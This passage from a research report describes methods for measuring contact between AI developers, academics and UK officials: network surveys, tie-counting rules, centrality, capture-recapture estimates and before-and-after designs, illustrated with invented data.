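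The main precedent is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protected companies that shared certain information about cyberattacks. Just Security says the law greatly improved legal certainty, but gives no figures on how much more companies shared afterwards. In November 2026, 35 business associations asked Congress to keep the law's ten-year extension in the defence bill, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. The request suggests that companies value the protection, but it is not evidence about joint delays, which the law was not designed to cover.

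Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the same defence bill earlier in the year. But a vote to open debate on the bill failed in July, and the Senate had still not begun debate by early November.

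## Surveys, interviews and network analysis

Most calls and messages between companies, academics and officials are not public, and notices under the Banks-Schiff bill would not be either. Researchers who want to count these calls and messages therefore have to ask the people involved.

### Choosing people and questions

A network survey asks people whom they deal with and how often. The researcher first has to decide whom to include, and staff lists can leave out relevant people. *Collecting survey-based social network information in work organizations* (Agneessens and Labianca, 2021) describes one company whose employees developed all its new products and another that relied partly on freelance inventors. A survey of the second company's payroll would have missed the freelancers. In AI, a survey limited to developers, universities and governments would miss non-profit evaluators such as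 METR.

If there is no complete list of people to study, researchers can build one by snowball sampling. They ask a few well-placed people to name others, contact those people, and continue until few new names appear. The result depends on whom they ask first. Starting with Yoshua Bengio, for example, will lead to different people than starting with a lobbyist.

Survey respondents can choose their contacts from a fixed list, called a roster, or name them from memory. *Survey-Based Measurement of Public Management and Policy Networks* (Henry, Lubell and McCoy, 2012) compared the two methods using data on regional planning in California. Rosters tended to produce many ties among a limited set of participants, while free recall produced fewer ties among a larger set. The paper recommends a hybrid, which in AI could be a roster of known safety and policy staff followed by blank lines for anyone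 else.

With free recall, respondents may also give different names for the same person, such as "Richard Smith" and "Dick Smith", and a blank answer could mean either that they had no contact or that they forgot it. But a long roster tires people, and an outdated one annoys them.

A usable question might be, "In the past three months, how often did you discuss the safety or regulation of frontier AI with this person?" The answers could be never, less than once a month, one to three times a month, one to three times a week, and daily. Agneessens and Labianca prefer a scale like this to a tick box because some people will tick almost every name. The period also matters, because over a year people forget some conversations and remember others as more recent than they were, while a single week may be unusual.

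Researchers who want to compare both sides' answers need matching questions. "From whom did you seek advice?" matches "Who sought advice from you?" but not "To whom did you give advice?", because people often give advice that nobody requested.

### Ties that only one side reports

People disagree about their own contacts even when they are asked matching questions. *Multilevel modelling of double-sampled clustered social networks with individual-level data* (2026) compared givers' and receivers' reports of the same help and found a correlation of only about 0.5, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

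A researcher can count a tie if either person reports it, or only if both do. Lee and Butts (2018), in *Mutual Assent or Unilateral Nomination?*, show that the better choice depends on how rare ties are. Requiring both reports produces fewer errors if:

real ties / absent ties < *f*(1 − *f*) / *m*(1 − *m*)

Here *f* is the chance that someone reports a tie that doesn't exist, and *m* is the chance that someone omits a real one. Suppose a survey covers 1,000 pairs of people, 50 of which were in contact. Each person omits one real tie in five and reports one absent tie in 50. The left side is 50/950, or 0.05, and the right side is 0.0196/0.16, or 0.12, so the researcher should count a tie only if both people report it.

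| Rule (invented data) | Real ties found | False ties | Ties counted | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either person reports it | 48 | 38 | 86 | 40 |
| Both people report it | 32 | Fewer than 1 | 32 | 18 |

The stricter rule is more accurate in the example because 950 pairs could produce a false tie and only 50 could produce a missed one. Lee and Butts also tested the rules on eight networks of friendship and advice in four organisations, and the stricter rule was more accurate in all eight. But neither rule's count in the example is close to the true total of 50. A researcher measuring how much contact there is should publish both counts.

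Secrecy makes the problem worse, because some groups will report less than others. VoxEU's *Missing transfers* warns that uneven reporting can bias results, using the example of payments between two ethnic groups. Suppose academics report 90% of their contacts, while developers' staff report only 40% because of confidentiality agreements. If the survey counts a tie when either person reports it, it will find 94% of ties between an academic and a developer's employee and 64% of those between two developers' employees. If it counts only ties that both people report, it will find 36% and 16%. Either way, developers' staff would seem to have less contact with one another than with academics, even if the true rates were the same.

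Statistical models such as those in *Latent Network Models to Account for Noisy, Multiply-Reported Social Network Data* (2021) can handle conflicting reports, but no model can recover a contact that both people hide.

### Four measures on an invented network

Imagine seven organisations: two companies (Alder and Birch), three universities (North, East and South), a testing institute and a ministry. All are invented. They have seven ties:

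- Alder with Birch, the testing institute and North
- Birch with the testing institute
- The testing institute with the ministry
- North with East and South

Density is the share of possible ties that exist. Seven organisations can form 21 pairs, so the density is 7/21, or 33%.

Centrality describes how well placed an organisation is in a network. The simplest version, degree centrality, is the number of ties an organisation has divided by the number it could have, which here is six. Betweenness centrality measures brokerage by calculating what share of the shortest routes between pairs of other organisations passes through the organisation.

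| Organisation (invented) | Ties | Degree centrality | Betweenness centrality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 3 | 50% | 60% |
| North | 3 | 50% | 60% |
| Testing institute | 3 | 50% | 33% |
| Birch | 2 | 33% | 0% |
| Ministry, East, South | 1 each | 17% each | 0% each |

Alder's score is 60% because it connects nine of the 15 pairs. Each of the three universities can reach Birch, the testing institute and the ministry only through Alder. A finding from East would pass through North, Alder and the testing institute before it reached the ministry, so academics would depend on a company to pass their findings to government.

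This result is fragile because, in a small network, one missing answer can make an organisation look like a gatekeeper when it isn't. If someone at North regularly calls the testing institute but doesn't mention it in the survey, adding that tie reduces Alder's betweenness from 60% to 10%. The measure also assumes that information takes the shortest route and that everyone passes it on, but Alder might keep East's finding to itself.

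Homophily is the tendency to form ties with others of the same type. Four of the seven ties (57%) are between organisations of the same type, compared with only five of the 21 possible pairs (24%), so these organisations favour their own type. As with the NCI for joint papers, the result means little without a sensible baseline.

Removing the brokers shows how much a network depends on them. Without Alder, the universities lose all contact with government, and homophily rises to 75%. When Roytburg and Miller removed the 100 best-connected authors from their network of AI safety and ethics authors, homophily rose from 83.1% to 85.8%. Removing 400 raised it to 90.7%. Co-authorship between safety and ethics therefore depends partly on a small group, though a good deal of it remains without them.

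### Networks in health policy

Many studies of policy networks do not measure the networks they discuss. In *Policy networks*, Oliver and Acuto (2015) found 136 relevant studies published since 2000, of which only 36 defined a tie and mapped who was tied to whom. They say that most of this literature does not specify the kind of tie, and that this undermines its conclusions.

The closest parallel to frontier AI may be obesity and diabetes policy in New Zealand, which academics, officials and the food industry all want to influence. *Who Are the Key Players Involved with Shaping Public Opinion and Policies* (de Bruin, Stayner and colleagues, 2018) describes a survey that began with 43 people. The researchers asked them to name others who influenced policy or public opinion. After five rounds, they had invited 188 people and received 101 usable responses (54%). The network had 272 people and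 697 direct ties, a density of 2%. Contact was most often monthly or twice a year.

Academics made up 34% of the network (93 people) and had 36% of the 105 ties that involved decision-makers. The food and drink industry had 17% of those ties but only 20 people in the network, so its representatives averaged about 0.9 such ties each, compared with about 0.4 for academics. Ties with decision-makers made up 25% of the industry's ties and 7% of academics'. A study of AI should report both totals and averages, because professors as a group could have more meetings with government than developers do, even if a typical professor has far fewer than a typical lobbyist.

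The New Zealand figures have two weaknesses. Staff at a university research centre chose the first 43 names, which may have increased the number of academics. None of the four politicians invited to take part replied, so the data on their ties come from other people's answers. Ministers would probably be just as hard to survey about AI.

Surveys can also separate giving research from asking for it. Shearer, Dion and Lavis (2014), in *Exchanging and using research evidence in health policy networks*, studied policies on child health, malaria and HIV in Burkina Faso. They identified 101 people who had helped form these policies and interviewed 69 of them. Across the three networks, they recorded 101 ties in which one person gave research to another but only 52 in which someone requested it. They counted a tie if either person reported it, so some ties may be false, but a good deal of research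 seems to have reached people who hadn't asked for it.

People with more ties were also more likely to use research in their policy work. Their contacts may have supplied useful studies, or people who already valued research may have made more contacts. A single round of interviews can't distinguish between these explanations.

Oliver and Faul, in *Networks and network analysis in evidence, policy and practice*, argue that mathematical methods and interviews answer different questions about networks, and that few researchers combine them. Mathematical methods can show who connects two groups, while interviews can show whether that person acts as an advocate or a neutral expert, and whether either side trusts them. The collection of studies they introduce includes evidence that policymakers with more varied contacts made more innovative decisions. This is encouraging for those who want more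 academics in AI policy, although innovative decisions aren't always better.

A search of websites and documents, supplemented by interviews, a workshop and a survey, found 346 organisations in 31 countries that try to connect research with policy. Many mainly send out findings, for example in policy briefs, and evaluations suggest that this does little by itself. Few of their programmes have been rigorously evaluated, so the number of fellowships and workshops on AI policy is a poor guide to how much they achieve.

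### What interviews and observation add

Interviews can reveal why a meeting took place. In the Netherlands, 27 knowledge brokers in environmental policy (nine each from science, government and consultancy) described their work. One consultant said clients usually called when people were "done talking to each other". One scientist asked other scientists the questions that officials felt too unsure of themselves to ask. Some brokers from science said organisers wanted them partly because their presence made a project look credible. All three could produce the same entry in a meeting register, with a date, a professor's name and "to discuss research".

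The third situation is especially relevant to AI, where both companies and governments can gain credibility from a well-known professor. But these are the brokers' own accounts, and the people they worked with might remember events differently.

Officials may speak more freely to someone who knows their field. For *Regulating Reality* (2025), a researcher who also worked in AI interviewed ten policymakers about AI-generated media and found that this background encouraged openness. The same background could also make an interviewer slow to question assumptions everyone in the field shares. The researcher recruited the interviewees by snowball sampling, which may have favoured people who already knew one another.

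Repeated contact with the same officials can show how a decision developed. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026) followed a US state before, during and after the release of its AI plan. Documents recorded what officials had decided but rarely the limits they worked under, so the researchers relied on interviews to learn about those limits.

Observation can reveal things that surveys and interviews miss, because people don't always describe their work accurately. For *Brokering behaviour change*, Feitsma (2019) spent time with behavioural scientists in the Dutch central government. The field's leading figures tended to present the work as a straightforward, apolitical use of science, but in practice it was a more complicated mix of analysis, designing choices and training colleagues. An observer at UK AISI could learn a lot about how staff negotiate with developers, but would probably need security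 clearance and permission from both AISI and the developers.

### Estimating meetings that nobody recorded

The overlap between two incomplete lists can help estimate how many items both leave out. Ecologists estimate animal populations the same way, by marking some animals, releasing them, and checking how many marked ones turn up in a second catch.

Suppose officials' diaries list 40 meetings with developers, and developers' calendars list 30 with those officials over the same period. Twenty meetings appear on both lists. (These numbers are invented.) Together the lists contain 40 + 30 − 20 = 50 different meetings. The diaries include 20 of the 30 meetings in the calendars, or two-thirds. If they also include two-thirds of all meetings, the total is:

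Estimated total = 40 × 30 / 20 = 60

So about ten meetings are on neither list. With numbers this small, the true total could be from about 50 to 70 by chance alone.

The method assumes that a meeting on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the second. This is doubtful here, because a formal meeting with an agenda will probably appear in both the diary and the calendar, while a chat after a conference may appear in neither. This makes the overlap larger than it would be if the lists were independent, so the estimate is too low.

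In a hypothetical set of 50 formal and 50 informal meetings, each list independently records 80% of the formal meetings and 20% of the informal ones.

| Invented data | True total | First list | Second list | On both | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal | 50 | 40 | 40 | 32 | 50 |
| Informal | 50 | 10 | 10 | 2 | 50 |
| All together | 100 | 50 | 50 | 34 | 74 |

Treating all the meetings alike misses about a quarter of them. Estimating the two kinds separately gives the right answer in this simplified example, but in practice an estimate based on only two meetings that appear on both lists would be very uncertain. A third list, perhaps from academics who attended, could also show whether two lists tend to record the same meetings.

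Matching errors have the opposite effect. If different spellings hide five of the 20 shared meetings in the first example, the estimate rises from 60 to 80. This could easily happen, because British records spell OpenAI two ways. The method also can't estimate types of meeting that never appear on any list, which may include classified briefings.

### A study of contact in Britain

Britain is a good place to try these methods because researchers can compare survey answers with published records of ministers' meetings. The government may also start publishing records of all special advisers' meetings, as the Ethics and Integrity Commission has proposed. Researchers who collect data now could compare contact before and after any such change.

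A study of about 200 people would be manageable:

| Group | People | How to choose them |
|---|---|---|
| Staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind | 60 | Safety and policy staff who deal with Britain |
| Academic safety researchers | 60 | 40 at random from authors of at least two recent safety papers; 20 from government panels |
| Non-profit evaluators | 20 | Staff who test models or advise officials |
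| Government | 60 | 20 special advisers and 40 civil servants, including UK AISI staff |

The two sets of academics need separate results, because panel members probably have much more contact than a typical academic.

The survey would ask about the previous three months, to match the quarterly returns, and would run at least twice before the rules change and twice after. It would cover meetings, calls and messages, joint papers, funding, access to models and job moves. The sample can be used to estimate how often people are in contact, but not to identify the main brokers, because people missing from it may provide other routes of contact.

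Response rates matter more in a network survey than in an ordinary poll. With New Zealand's 54% response rate, at least one person would have replied in about 79% of the pairs in the sample, but both would have replied in only 29%. Agneessens and Labianca have achieved response rates of 80–100% by explaining their surveys in person to small groups. This takes about seven working days for 200 people in one organisation, and would take longer across a dozen organisations.

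### Combining the channels

Researchers can combine survey answers and public records in one table, with a row for each contact showing the people, their employers, the date, channel, direction and source. Each person needs a single identifier, so that a meeting in both a minister's return and a survey counts once. Researchers can also use the sources to correct each other. For example, the list for the May 2025 roundtable shows who attended, and researchers could survey the attendees to find out which of them talked.

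The analysis should keep the channels separate. If a professor and a company share one paper, one grant and 20 messages, adding these up gives 22 ties, nearly all of them messages, although the grant may have paid for two years of work. Reporting contact through three channels, with the frequency of each, is more informative. Policy citations from Overton belong in a different table, because an official can cite a paper without meeting its author.

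### Confidentiality

A network survey can be confidential but not anonymous, because the researcher has to know who named whom. Agneessens and Labianca replace names with codes and never report results for groups of five or fewer. Surveys of AI contacts need more care, because readers could easily identify the head of a small policy team even from a diagram without names. Researchers should publish only totals for large groups and destroy the list that links codes to names after the last survey round.

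OpenAI has fired employees over suspected leaks, so staff at AI companies have reason to fear a survey about their outside contacts. Their employer's permission would protect them, but it would also give the company a say in the questions. Agneessens and Labianca recall managers who wouldn't allow questions about "conflict" but accepted questions about "adversaries". Even with permission, few people will report contact that their employer has forbidden. The survey shouldn't ask what people discussed, and companies shouldn't be able to veto the results.

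### Before and after a rule change

If special advisers have to publish all their meetings, the official figures from before and after the change won't be comparable, but the survey's figures will be because its questions would stay the same.

The study also needs a comparison group, since contact may be growing anyway. Civil servants below the senior grades could serve, if their meetings remain unpublished. Suppose special advisers averaged six contacts with developers per quarter before the change and five afterwards, while these civil servants went from six to eight. (These figures are invented too.)

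Estimated effect = (5 − 6) − (8 − 6) = −3

On this reasoning, special advisers would also have reached eight contacts without the new rule, so the rule reduced their contact by three per quarter. That holds only if the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend, which the earlier rounds can help to check. Companies might also respond to the rule by calling civil servants instead of advisers. The calculation would then exaggerate the effect, and some contact would have moved out of public view.

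### A separate test for influence

None of these measures shows whether contact changed a decision. De Bruin and colleagues asked people to rate their own influence, and the ratings did not correlate strongly with either their position in the network or the number of people who named them as influential. So a map of contacts can't be used to measure influence, and people's own estimates may not be reliable either.

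Influence can also occur without contact, for instance when an official changes a rule after reading a preprint. A test of influence should therefore start with decisions instead of meetings. Before a consultation, officials could write down what they plan to do and why. Researchers could then compare the final rule with both that plan and outsiders' requests.

An experiment would provide better evidence. UK AISI could offer 40 government policy teams a briefing on new test results, with 20 chosen at random to receive it first. If eight of those 20 teams then changed their plans, compared with three of the others, the briefing may have caused about five of the changes, though with so few teams the difference could be due to chance. Ministers probably wouldn't let anyone randomize their meetings with Anthropic, so the most important contacts would remain the hardest to test.
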